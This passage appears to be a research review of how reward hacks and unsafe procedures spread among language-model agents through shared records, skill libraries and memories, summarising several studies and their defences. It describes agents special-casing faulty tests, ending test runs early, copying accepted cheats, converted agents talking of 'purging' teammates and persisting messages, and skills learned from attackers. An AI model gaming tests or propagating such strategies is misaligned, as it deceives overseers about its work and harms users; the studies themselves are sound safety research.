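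A more capable model solves more problems honestly, which lowers R, but it may also be better at reproducing a trick it has seen, which raises θ₁. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine whether R rises or falls. Not everything that counts towards u₀ is honest. A program that lists the expected answers passes both the ordinary tests and the stricter check, so Hu and colleagues' measure counts it among the work that dilutes hacks.

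To estimate R, Hu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the trick of ending the test run early. Each model attempted every problem eight times with one hack and four sound programs as examples, and eight times with five sound programs. Neither model produced a hack when all five examples were sound, in line with the third assumption. The researchers repeated the estimates on a hard set for each model, containing the problems it had solved in at most four of eight unaided attempts. They also separated hacks with comments justifying the trick from hacks without such comments.

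The estimated R was above 1 only for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks with justified hacks, where it was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34). For the same model and tasks, R was below 1 when the hacks came without justifications. Consistent with these estimates, hacks declined in every chain where R was below 1 both with and without justifications. They multiplied in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains on hard tasks, rising sharply between the second and third steps as justifications became common.

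The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only two related models and one kind of hack. The chains that grew also broke an assumption of the theorem, because the typical hack changed from step to step. R seems to have started below 1 and risen above it as agents added better excuses. Someone who measured R only once, on the original hack, would have predicted that it would die out.

Hu and colleagues tested dilution more directly in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains on hard tasks, by drawing a fraction π of the candidate programs from code already known to be sound. The factor then becomes

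R(π) = (1 − π)kθ₁ / ((1 − π)u₀ + π).

From separate measurements of θ₁ and u₀, they predicted that R would fall to 1 when π was about 0.53. They then ran three chains at each of four levels of π. Hacks multiplied with no added code, persisted at π = 0.36, and declined at 0.53 and 0.69. At the highest level, all three chains had stopped passing on hacks by the third step. Adding vetted work to a store can apparently stop a hack from spreading, but when agents copy the hack this readily, more than half of the candidates may have to be vetted. The predicted threshold also implies that when one of five examples was a justified hack, over a fifth of attempts copied it.

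The formula gives a different condition for influence-seeking notes, which Hu and colleagues didn't study. Suppose a note promotes some long-term aim and has no effect on whether a program passes. An agent that repeats the note still has to solve the problem honestly, so the chance of a passing program that contains the note is c × u₀, where c is the chance that an agent repeats a note it has seen once. Substituting this for θ₁ gives R = kc, because u₀ cancels out. Hard tasks, which help a test cheat because honest attempts often fail, would give the note no advantage, and skilled agents would not dilute it. With five examples per attempt, the note would spread if more than one in five agents that saw it once repeated it.

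### Reviewers

A reviewer that checks programs before the next agent reads them changes both parts of the fraction. If it accepts a share a_h of hacks and a share a_g of other passing work, then a_h kθ₁xₜ hacks and a_g u₀ honest programs get through per attempt. Hu and colleagues prove in their appendix that the new factor is

R × a_h / a_g.

If R = 2.5 and the reviewer accepts 20% of hacks and 90% of honest work, the new factor is about 0.56, and the hack dies out. A reviewer that accepts 40% of both leaves the factor at 2.5, because it rejects honest work at the same rate as hacks. To bring a factor of 3.40 below 1, the reviewer must accept hacks less than 29% as often as honest work. For a factor at the upper end of the confidence interval, the limit is 16%.

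The result assumes that the reviewer is equally strict regardless of which examples a program's author had read, and that rejected work disappears from view. Vaid's agents often copied cheats that stayed in the record with a "rejected" label, so a reviewer that only labels cheats would be less effective than the formula implies. A reviewer that sends comments back to the author may also change θ₁ and u₀, in which case Hu and colleagues recommend measuring both with the reviewer in place.

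### Cheating that starts without an example

Some agents cheat with nothing to copy, as 7% of Vaid's agents did when they worked alone on problems with a faulty test. Suppose that hacks which arise this way make up a small share σ of passing work at every step. The next share is then about σ + Rxₜ, and it stops changing when x = σ + Rx, so

x = σ / (1 − R)  if R is below 1.

With σ = 1%, the share of hacks settles at about 2.7% when R = 0.625 and at 10% when R = 0.9. Hu and colleagues define the rate of unprompted hacking but set it to zero in their theorem, so they don't state this formula, which is inferred from their equations. The formula holds only while the share stays small, and R should count only the additional hacking an example causes, which means replacing θ₁ with θ₁ minus the unprompted rate.

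A store can therefore have a steady level of cheating even though no cheat in it could spread on its own. Deleting every cheat would help only briefly. In the example with R = 0.625, the share would return to about 90% of its old level after five steps. Reducing either R or σ lowers the level permanently.

Unprompted cases also make the threshold at R = 1 less sharp. *Emergence of event cascades in inhomogeneous networks* (2016) models an epidemic in which some people fall ill without catching the disease from anyone. The infected share never reaches zero, and it rises smoothly through R = 1 as the disease becomes more contagious. Someone monitoring a skill library therefore shouldn't expect a clear warning when R crosses the threshold.

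Epidemiologists use the same relation in reverse to measure R. In Iran, 21% of measles cases between 2014 and 2016 came from abroad. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* calculates R as 1 minus that share, or 0.79. If a store recorded which entries each agent had read, its owners could estimate R the same way, using the share of cheats by agents that had read no earlier cheat. This would underestimate R if some agents had learned to cheat from sources the store didn't record, because their cheats would be wrongly included in that share.

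Another method estimates R from the number of cases that descend from each original case. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith applied it to monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (2013). Outbreak sizes alone gave an R of 0.30, the same as detailed tracing of who infected whom. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith also warn that when a few cases cause most of the infections, investigators who ignore this will be too confident that R has changed. Installations of public skills are concentrated in a few popular ones, so the warning probably applies to skill libraries too.

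### What a real library adds

In Hu and colleagues' chains, each agent reads only its predecessor's work. Most shared stores are more complicated, and nobody has yet tested the formula on one. The likely effects below are therefore inferences from the formula.

Entries accumulate in a real library, which should slow both growth and decline. Suppose a tenth of the entries are new in each round. With R = 2.5, the share of hacks in the whole library would at first grow by 15% per round instead of 150%. With R = 0.625, the share would halve in about 18 rounds, compared with one or two in a chain. The threshold is still R = 1, but a hack would be much less likely to disappear by chance, because it stays available until someone deletes it.

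Ranking by past success should raise R if cheating can improve the measure of success. If each of an agent's k examples is twice as likely to be a given hack as a given honest entry, R doubles from 0.625 to 1.25. This is consistent with another of Hu and colleagues' experiments, in which several models that assigned tasks preferred the agent that cheated. Searching by similarity could raise R further, since it retrieves shortcuts for agents that are already stuck, whose u₀ is low. Ranking by hidden tests or later human corrections should lower R.

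When different models use one store, a strategy's R depends on the averages of their θ₁ and u₀. Suppose half of all attempts come from a model with θ₁ = 0.09 and u₀ = 0.1, and half from one with θ₁ = 0.01 and u₀ = 0.7. R would be 4.5 if only the first model used the store, and about 0.07 if only the second did. When they share it, the averages are θ₁ = 0.05 and u₀ = 0.4, so R is again 0.625. The second model, which is stronger and more honest, keeps the cheat from spreading as long as both models read and write in the same place. If the first model's users set up their own library, the cheat would spread there.

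*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) allows for any pattern of contact between models. It uses a grid of numbers, each giving how many sessions of one model a misbehaving session of another converts before it recovers or someone stops it. The grid's largest eigenvalue, its long-run growth factor, takes the place of R. If it is below 1, each spontaneous case leads to a limited number of others on average. Wu and colleagues haven't measured these numbers, and they caution that testing a single handover between two agents isn't enough to determine the growth factor.

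Repeated edits could push R either way. If each rewrite has a 70% chance of losing the cheat, a factor of 2.5 drops to 0.75. But an edit that keeps the cheat may remove a warning or add a reason to use it, as happened in the chains where justifications grew more persuasive. The entries that later agents copy most readily will be over-represented among those that survive editing, so the average θ₁ may rise over time even if most edits weaken the cheat.

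## Experiments on agents copying cheats from a shared record

How far a cheat spreads depends on how often agents cheat after they have seen one. Vaid measured this in 17 experiments covering 20,111 agent sessions and six commercial models. Most of the sessions used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid preregistered the design, predictions and analysis of each experiment. The work has not yet been peer reviewed.

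Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. For example, if a function should double a number, the faulty test might expect it to turn 3 into 7. Correct code fails this test, but an agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 7 whenever the input is 3. The instructions always forbade agents from changing the tests or writing special cases for them. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to write ABORT and explain why.

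Agents in teams could also open a shared record, a file with the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats appeared in the record as accepted and honest work as rejected.

### What set off the first cheats

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, in which agents were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

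In the teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because teams weren't randomly assigned to have one in their record, and the problems that tempted one agent to cheat would also have tempted its teammates.

Experiments with planted records are fairer because they give agents the same problems and change only what the record contains. The models' instructions prohibited the cheat, but even with no example of it in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 44% of the time, gpt-5.6-terra 17% and gpt-4.1 9%. A single accepted cheat in the record raised those rates to 96%, 58% and 86%, and three raised them to 100%, 68% and 94%.

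Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it could see an accepted cheat. Therefore, not every capable model copies the cheats it sees.

### A new problem, with and without the conversation

A skill library is meant to help agents with later problems, while a team record covers only one. To test whether cheating carried over, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when the second problem followed in the same conversation. Of those whose first record had been empty, 32% cheated on the second problem.

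In another experiment, the first agent wrote notes and a fresh agent solved the second problem with only those notes. The rates were 39% and 32%, so the gap shrank from 38 points to 7. With 168 agents in each group, the true difference could, by a rough calculation, be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 17 points, so the notes may have passed on a weak effect or none.

Whatever made the first agent more willing to cheat mostly stayed in its conversation. This is the study's most reassuring result for anyone who runs a skill library, because a library also replaces the conversation with a written summary. If libraries work like these notes, one agent's bad experience on one task would have little effect on later agents.

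These results may not carry over to shared skill libraries. The cheats in these experiments were tied to one wrong number in one test, so even a complete description would have been little help on a different problem. A skip marker, by contrast, works on any project that uses the same test program. The agents also left ordinary handover notes, whereas SkillClaw records the steps that made a session succeed. Finally, a fresh agent read the notes once, but a popular skill reaches thousands of agents, so even a small effect on each could produce many cheats.

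The result probably applies best to stores that keep short lessons in prose. A store that keeps raw code or pieces of trajectories along with a mark for success is more like Vaid's team record, where agents copied readily.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether one cheat could spread through a large organisation. Each agent worked on a single problem for five rounds and saw the unlabelled code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code.

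The networks worked on two programming problems. On one, in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On the other, no agents cheated in 3,055 sessions, a third of all network sessions, even though those networks also had a planted cheater. The evidence that cheating spreads through networks therefore comes from only one problem, and it isn't clear why agents didn't cheat on the other.

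Even where cheating spread, the planted agent started only part of it. Its six neighbours made up about 3% of the 191 live agents in a network, so its influence alone can't explain a cheating rate of 11% after one round. Some of the rest may have come from agents seeing honest attempts fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. These failures may convince agents that the ordinary way won't work.

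Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The 2% is well below the first round's 11%, probably because it includes the networks where nobody cheated. If so, part of the gap between 44% and 2% comes from a difference between two problems, not from the neighbours' behaviour. Vaid also compared clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours are neighbours of one another, with networks whose links were shuffled. In the clustered networks 26% of agents cheated, compared with 34% in the shuffled ones, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

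### One agent trained to cheat

Unlike Vaid, who used ordinary models, Hu and colleagues studied groups in which one agent had learned to cheat during its own training and the others hadn't. They trained four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on about 47,000 synthetic documents about coding tests. The documents described tricks for getting past such tests and condemned them as misaligned. After ordinary instruction training, the models practised hard contest problems and earned a reward whenever the automated tests passed. All four came to use the tricks anyway, even though their instructions didn't mention them.

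Two of these models served as sources of cheats for 14 clean target models. One source mostly added a file that changed how the test program reported results, and the other mostly ended the test run early. In a control, Hu and colleagues used sources that had only the documents or only the reward training. Targets that read the work of these control sources almost never cheated, and the highest rate was 2.1%.

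Vaid mentions another study, *When Verification Becomes a Training Signal*, a 2026 workshop paper by Muralimohan and colleagues. It also began by inducing one agent to cheat, and it also reports that reward hacking can pass from one agent to others. Studies with this design can measure what follows a first cheat, but not how often first cheats occur.

Hu and colleagues tried several ways of passing the source's work to the targets. In the simplest, a target read three, five or ten of the source's programs for other tasks, with a header stating that each had passed the automated grader. In the shared-memory experiment, the source and the target separately solved the same new task in each of 12 rounds. Both programs and their test results were then stored in a common memory, which the target could consult in later rounds. In a third setting, the source wrote plans in ordinary language instead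 of code, and the target received each one as a plan from the team's "shared planning memory".

The table gives the percentage of programs that contained a confirmed cheat when the source was the model that altered test reports.

| Target model | After five example programs | With shared memory | After one plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6 | 28.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
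| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7 | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |

Small models taught much larger ones to cheat, but the size of the effect varied enormously. A model that resisted a trick in one form could still copy it in another. Llama-3.3-70B ignored the trick when it saw it in code but followed it when a plan spelled it out. Claude Opus 4.7 did roughly the opposite. Hu and colleagues suggest that to copy a trick from code, a model must be willing to use it and able to recognise and implement it. A written plan removes most of that difficulty, and a well-written skill would too.

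About 72% of the plans openly or covertly told the coder to cheat, nearly always openly, but even Llama-3.3-70B carried out only a minority of these plans on its first attempt. When the planner could revise its plan after each failure, the share of problems on which Llama cheated at least once rose to 41%. With a clean planner, the target models cheated on at most 1% of problems, so repeated failure alone didn't cause the cheating.

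The shared-memory experiment is the closest to the stores that companies use, and for most models its rates were well below those for the five hand-picked examples. One likely reason is that the memory also contained the target's own work and the source's failed attempts. But the target received the whole memory, whereas a store that searched for successful entries would give it a more selective sample, perhaps closer to the hand-picked examples.

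### After the source has gone

In Hu and colleagues' chains of agents, only the first target agent had direct contact with the source agent. Even so, on the tasks that were hard for each model, cheating by altering the test reports stayed common among Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 agents through six steps of the chain.

The trick of ending the test run early spread more easily as Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed it down a chain with better excuses. The original source had often submitted little more than the command that ended the run, while later agents put the command inside otherwise normal programs. Qwen3-235B cheated 12% of the time after reading five programs from the original source and 67% of the time after reading five from the sixth agent in the chain. For clean copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 28% to 69%. The versions from the chain also spread better through shared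 memory, where Qwen3-235B's rate rose from 20% to 61%.

The cheating agent could gain influence even when no other agent copied it. Hu and colleagues had models act as managers that assigned each task to one of four coders. The manager could see every coder's pass record and some or all of its earlier code. Several managers chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model in the same position. They still did so when Hu and colleagues removed information about size and cost. A manager that relies on pass rates will tend to give more work to whoever cheats, and if the team shares its code, the other coders will also see more bad examples.

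### Why the studies rank models differently

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that copied cheats most often, and GPT-5.5 hardly copied any. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied them and Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Someone who read only one of the studies could be misled about which company's models are safer.

The results don't directly contradict each other, because no commercial model appears in both studies. Even within Hu and colleagues' study, the Claude models range from about 4% for Sonnet 4.6 to 74% for Opus 4.7.

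The tasks differed too. Vaid explicitly prohibited cheating and gave agents an acceptable way to stop. Hu and colleagues neither prohibited cheating nor told their coding agents how to give up, so their experiments test what a model does by default. No honest program could pass Vaid's tasks, but a good enough agent could pass Hu and colleagues' tasks honestly, so a strong model such as GPT-5.5 may have had less need to cheat on them.

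Hu and colleagues' experiment with feedback gives some support for this. They returned the error messages to agents whose first attempt had failed and allowed up to eight more rounds. GPT-5.5, which had copied less than 1% of the time, then cheated at least once in about 25% of these cases after reading ten programs from the source that altered test reports. This figure isn't comparable with the single-attempt rates because it covers several attempts at problems the model had already failed. It does show that a model that rarely cheats on its first attempt may still cheat when it is given more attempts after failing.

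The two studies also counted different things. The typical cheat in Vaid's experiments was code that returns the expected answer for a particular test input, which Hu and colleagues' measure doesn't count. A company that wants to know whether its agents will spread cheats through a store should test its own models on its own kind of task, with the examples the store would retrieve.

### Permission and method

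An agent might copy an accepted cheat because acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed, or because the record contains working code for a test it couldn't otherwise pass. If the agent copies mainly because cheating seems allowed, changing the label or reversing the acceptance should stop the spread, but if it copies mainly to get the code, the entry has to be removed.

Several of Vaid's experiments separate the two. The table combines results for gpt-5.6-luna from three of them. The agents in the upper right cell worked alone and the others worked in teams, so the comparison is approximate.

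| | No information about acceptance | Passing code is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view | 6% (4 of 68) | 44% (30 of 68) |
| A teammate's cheat in view | 64% (54 of 84) | 96% (81 of 84) |

Each cause had a large effect on its own. Signs of acceptance made many agents cheat even when they had no cheat to copy, and almost two thirds of agents cheated when they saw a cheat with no sign of acceptance.

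Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, mainly because changing only the label changed how many agents copied. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, agents in the Hugging Face attack similarly cited their peers' actions. Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision, so the label experiments are better evidence. Vaid also looked inside a small open model for a signal associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and agents that saw the same cheat unlabelled scored 0.35, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

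The audit result also shows that 68% of agents still copied a cheat they knew had been punished, which permission can't explain. The look of the code mattered as well. When the experimenters wrote the accepted cheat, 11 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 48 of 84 when an agent had written it. Hu and colleagues likewise found that models copied a file resembling ordinary test equipment far more than a bare command that ended the run. Agents seem to copy what looks like sensible code, but every cheater in Vaid's first experiment wrote original code rather than simply pasting it.

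Hu and colleagues gave a clean model four candidate programs, one of them from the cheating source, and had it write the team's final version. When no honest candidate had passed the tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the trick that altered test reports in 35% of its final programs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 23%. When at least one honest candidate had passed, both rates fell below 1%. The cheat was marked as passing in both cases, so these results also suggest that the models copied it as a way to pass the tests rather than because of the mark.

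An agent that sees a teammate's odd-looking answer accepted may also conclude that the test is right and the problem description is wrong. When Vaid added a note to the record saying that the test was known to be faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. Some of the copying in the first two models may therefore have been an honest mistake about what the user wanted, although the note could also have reminded agents of the rule.

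### Labels, warnings and code review

Labeling cheats is the easiest remedy, but a weak one. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record with their labels, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them (34%) cheated anyway. A notice telling agents that the record was for information only barely helped either. With the notice, gpt-4.1's cheating rate was 80%, compared with 86% without it. Removing rejected cheats is the obvious next step, but Vaid hasn't tested whether it would stop the copying. A library could keep them in a separate archive for auditors, where working agents can't retrieve them.

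Warnings from honest teammates worked better, as long as they came early. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate posted a warning, and 2 when two did. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them.

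A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record labelled the cheat accepted, and 20% if it carried no label. Vaid thinks this helps explain why agents in a Google DeepMind study reported a cheat to their group but couldn't stop it. Where the message appears may matter too. A note above an honest agent's code, saying that it had aborted, made almost no difference. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 without it. This suggests that in a shared library, posting a complaint under an approved skill will do much less than withdrawing both the skill and its approval.

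Hu and colleagues tested whether reviewing code before delivery would reduce cheating. In the planner experiments, they asked each coder to check whether its program really solved the problem and to rewrite it if it didn't. This reduced cheating for every model they tested, but most still cheated sometimes. Using a separate model as the reviewer blocked most cheats. When they also sent the reviewer's objections back to the planner and coder for another attempt, delivered cheats fell to zero or nearly zero with several of the reviewing models.

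Even the reviewers that were best at catching cheats also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more cheats when they could see that the program had passed the automated tests, so a reviewer for a skill library should probably judge an entry before seeing its score. Hu and colleagues recommend checking final work with a second evaluator that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, and Vaid recommends running hidden tests before labeling anything "accepted".

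### Ideas that don't improve the score

An agent has a reason to adopt a cheat it reads about, because the cheat gets its work through the tests, but it has to be persuaded to adopt an aim that a note promotes. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas of this second kind, which lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. It found that such ideas can spread, but that the risk is currently limited and fairly easy to reduce.

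The researchers introduced the ideas themselves, using a language model to repeatedly rewrite a set of prompts and keeping those that spread best, so the results show what a deliberate effort can achieve. Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The other two, the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans, were harmful.

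In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One began with the prompt and could only send messages. An agent counted as converted if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the idea. Harmful ideas generally spread less than benign ones. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, a Qwen 3.5 model and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Converted Gemini agents abandoned their coding work, discussed "purging" unconverted teammates and tried to make their messages survive restarts. More serious actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent sent commands to a service outside its workspace.

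Conversion was much less common when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to persuade the rest. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined longer chains in a second setting, where agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation. An idea could last only if an agent saved it in the files for its next session.

Some ideas spread through ten such meetings, but their content often changed. One began as a request that agents write down a position on the rights of AI systems, and by the later meetings only a promise to treat the next mind as real remained. A message about American dominance turned into a document about the computer hardware that the agents ran on. Agents restated each idea in their own words and mixed it with their existing instructions to be helpful, which usually made it milder. The versions that survived best often included an order to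 copy the text exactly.

A skill library would automatically give agents exact copies of an entry, so an idea wouldn't become milder unless agents rewrote the entry. But agents that read skills are usually busy with a task, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that idle agents without a task or an identity were the most susceptible.

The Redwood Research essay on memetic spread describes a hypothetical note about AI welfare, and AI welfare was one of the ideas that moved easily between models here. Papadopoulos and colleagues class it as benign, and much of it was discussion. They didn't observe an agent with this concern inventing a plan to spread it, because they had supplied both the concern and the instruction to pass it on.

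Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune to them. This warning worked better than most of those Vaid tested, perhaps because it came from the operator before any exposure and the ideas offered the agent no benefit. Vaid's agents also had standing instructions that explicitly banned the cheat, but most of them still copied it once a teammate's version had been accepted. A warning that protects agents from a strange manifesto may therefore be much less effective against a procedure that makes their work pass.

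## Experiments on skills and memories that carry unsafe strategies to later agents

Vaid's agents passed on little of their willingness to cheat through ordinary handover notes. Skills, which agents write specifically for reuse, seem to carry unsafe methods further. The unsafe Git hook was one example from experiments by Mao and colleagues, who also compared methods of learning skills and tested safeguards.

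### Skills learned from a malicious user

The benchmark has 525 tasks, grouped into 25 episodes of 21. Each episode runs in seven blocks of three tasks. The first six blocks alternate between harmful requests from an attacker, which come first, and related but harmless work. A learning method updates the skill library after each one. The last block is a new session of harmless tasks, in which the agent keeps only the final library from the earlier work. A clean agent did every harmless task safely in a trial run, so any harm in the new session should come from the library.

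The episodes show three ways a lesson can lose a distinction that made it safe. In eight episodes, a harmless label such as "standard setup" becomes attached to an unsafe procedure. In another eight, an automated job is acceptable only for some data or permissions, and the skill leaves out that limit. In the remaining nine, the attacker has the agent collect, process and send data, while later users need only the part that stays on their own machine. An automated testing agent found these patterns, and Mao and colleagues kept only those that reliably produced unsafe skills or later harm. The results therefore show how severe the problem can be in cases chosen because they work, but don't estimate how often it happens in normal use.

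Four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) ran the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each used five methods of turning experience into skills, and Hermes also used its own built-in method. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 went on to do harm. The table shows results from the new session with Claude Code, as percentages of 75 tasks.

| Learning method | Agent retrieved an unsafe skill | Agent did harm | Agent finished the user's task |
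|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| EvoSkill | 53.3 | 28.0 | 61.3 |
| AutoSkill | 49.3 | 18.7 | 65.3 |
| SkillsVote | 42.7 | 16.0 | 61.3 |
| SkillOpt | 10.7 | 1.3 | 45.3 |
| SkillClaw | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.0 |

These figures come from a second judge model, which Mao and colleagues used to check the first. On a sample of 450 runs, it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 94% of the time, about as often as the reviewers agreed with one another.

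SkillClaw, the safest method here, taught Claude Code almost nothing useful. With OpenClaw it again did no harm according to this judge, but the agent finished only 17.3% of its tasks, compared with 24.0% without learning. SkillClaw favors small edits, which may explain why it passed on so little that was either useful or unsafe. Each episode had its own library, so the experiment didn't test SkillClaw's main purpose, which is to pool many users' sessions.

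SkillsVote's admission rule doesn't exclude an unsafe Git hook, because such a hook can be both successful and reusable. SkillsVote's rate of harm was 16.0% with Claude Code and 4.0% with OpenClaw. Both programs ran the same model, so the way each one writes, finds and loads skills must make a large difference. By the first judge's count, EvoSkill's rate of harm was between 25.3% and 30.7% with every program, and SkillOpt's was zero.

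A company that chose a method by its usefulness wouldn't notice the problem. Learning helped agents finish more of the harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also raised the attacker's success rate in 17. In 12 of the 15 combinations where agents did harm in the new session, they also finished more of the users' tasks there than they did without learning.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the attacker's tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, and agents finished about as many tasks as before. The attack also needed an agent that would carry out malicious tasks. Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.7 achieved the attacker's goal in 56% of them before it learned anything. A model that refused such requests would leave fewer unsafe successes to learn from.

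In a further test of two combinations, three malicious tasks were enough to more than double the rate of harm, from 16.0% with none to 35.3%. After nine, it reached 41.3%. The starting rate is well above the 1.5% in the other control, so the increase is more informative than the levels. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates changed the rates of harm by no more than 2.5 percentage points. When the attack came early in an episode, agents did harm in 40.7% of the harmless tasks during learning, compared with 19.8% when it came late, because an early attack meant they did more of their work with the unsafe skill already in the library.

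### SafeEvolve and what it costs

Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard, SafeEvolve, that works with existing learning methods. When a method proposes a skill, a critic model reads it along with a record of its origin, past edits and results, and marks the unsafe parts. A second component deletes those parts or narrows rules that are too general, but it can't add text. If the repaired skill works and has a lower risk score, it enters the library. Otherwise, the original enters with the critic's assessment attached.

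SafeEvolve also acts when agents use skills. It ranks skills by estimated usefulness and risk, counts each harmful result against every skill the agent had retrieved, and retires skills that accumulate too many. This requires somebody or something to notice the harm, and a hook that sends a password file to an outside address might cause no visible problem for months.

The table gives results for OpenClaw, averaged over AutoSkill and EvoSkill. They cover 150 tasks in new sessions.

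| Safeguard | Agent did harm (%) | Agent finished the user's task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3 | 52.0 |
| Same controls, but judging only usefulness | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3 | 59.3 |

SafeEvolve cut harm by about four fifths, but it also lowered the share of tasks agents finished in the new session by 12.7 percentage points. It had almost no effect on completion during the earlier learning tasks, so the loss appeared only when agents had to rely on the final library. Most of the loss seems to come from retiring skills. Without that step, agents finished 60.7% of tasks and did harm in 5.3%. SafeEvolve-UP, a gentler version, tests each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks and puts doubtful ones in a reversible quarantine. It recovered most of the lost usefulness.

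SecureClaw, an existing tool that applies fixed security rules, allowed harm in only one more task out of 150 than SafeEvolve, and agents finished many more tasks with it. However, agents using SecureClaw retrieved an unsafe skill in 24.7% of tasks, compared with 8.7% for SafeEvolve, so SecureClaw relied more on stopping harmful actions at the last moment. Even a version that judged skills only by usefulness removed more than half of the harm, which suggests that much of the unsafe material was poor advice that a well-kept library would drop anyway.

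### Harmless experience and the loss of refusals

An agent can become less safe without learning any particular unsafe procedure. Shao and colleagues, who introduced the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong, let a coding agent called SE-Agent work on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and save the strategies that helped. They tested it with requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of them before it had any memory and 54.4% when it could see the saved strategies. The share of requests counted as successful attacks rose only from 0.6% to 20.6%, because the agent often didn't refuse but also didn't do everything the request asked.

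The model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had the same weights throughout. The agent learned the strategies from its own work on legitimate tasks, and nobody had tried to corrupt them. However, the experiment used only one model and one benchmark, and the longer prompt alone might have distracted the agent from its safety training.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks on websites or in simulated households. The agents then carried out more harmful requests on all three safety tests, by about 2 to 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, rose from 17% to 23% on a test with harmful browser tasks and from 30.1% to 39.0% on a test of household dangers.

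In another part of the study, agents updated their memories as they worked. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser requests without a memory and 51% with one. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memory with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the increase came mainly from the memory's content rather than its length. Retrieving more entries made GPT-4o less safe on another test, even though each entry was harmless.

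Nearly all the entries described how to do something, and few if any described a reason to stop. An entry about lighting a stove helps when someone wants dinner, but it also makes an agent more likely to light the stove when that would start a fire. Zhao and colleagues read cases where a memory had changed a safe response into an unsafe one, and attributed most of them to practical instructions of this kind.

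In other cases, the memory had only taught the agent the correct output format. Earlier, a formatting mistake had kept the agent from carrying out the harmful request, so its apparent safety was partly due to a lack of skill. These cases accounted for 38.9% of the changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household tests, but only 9.1% in the browser tests.

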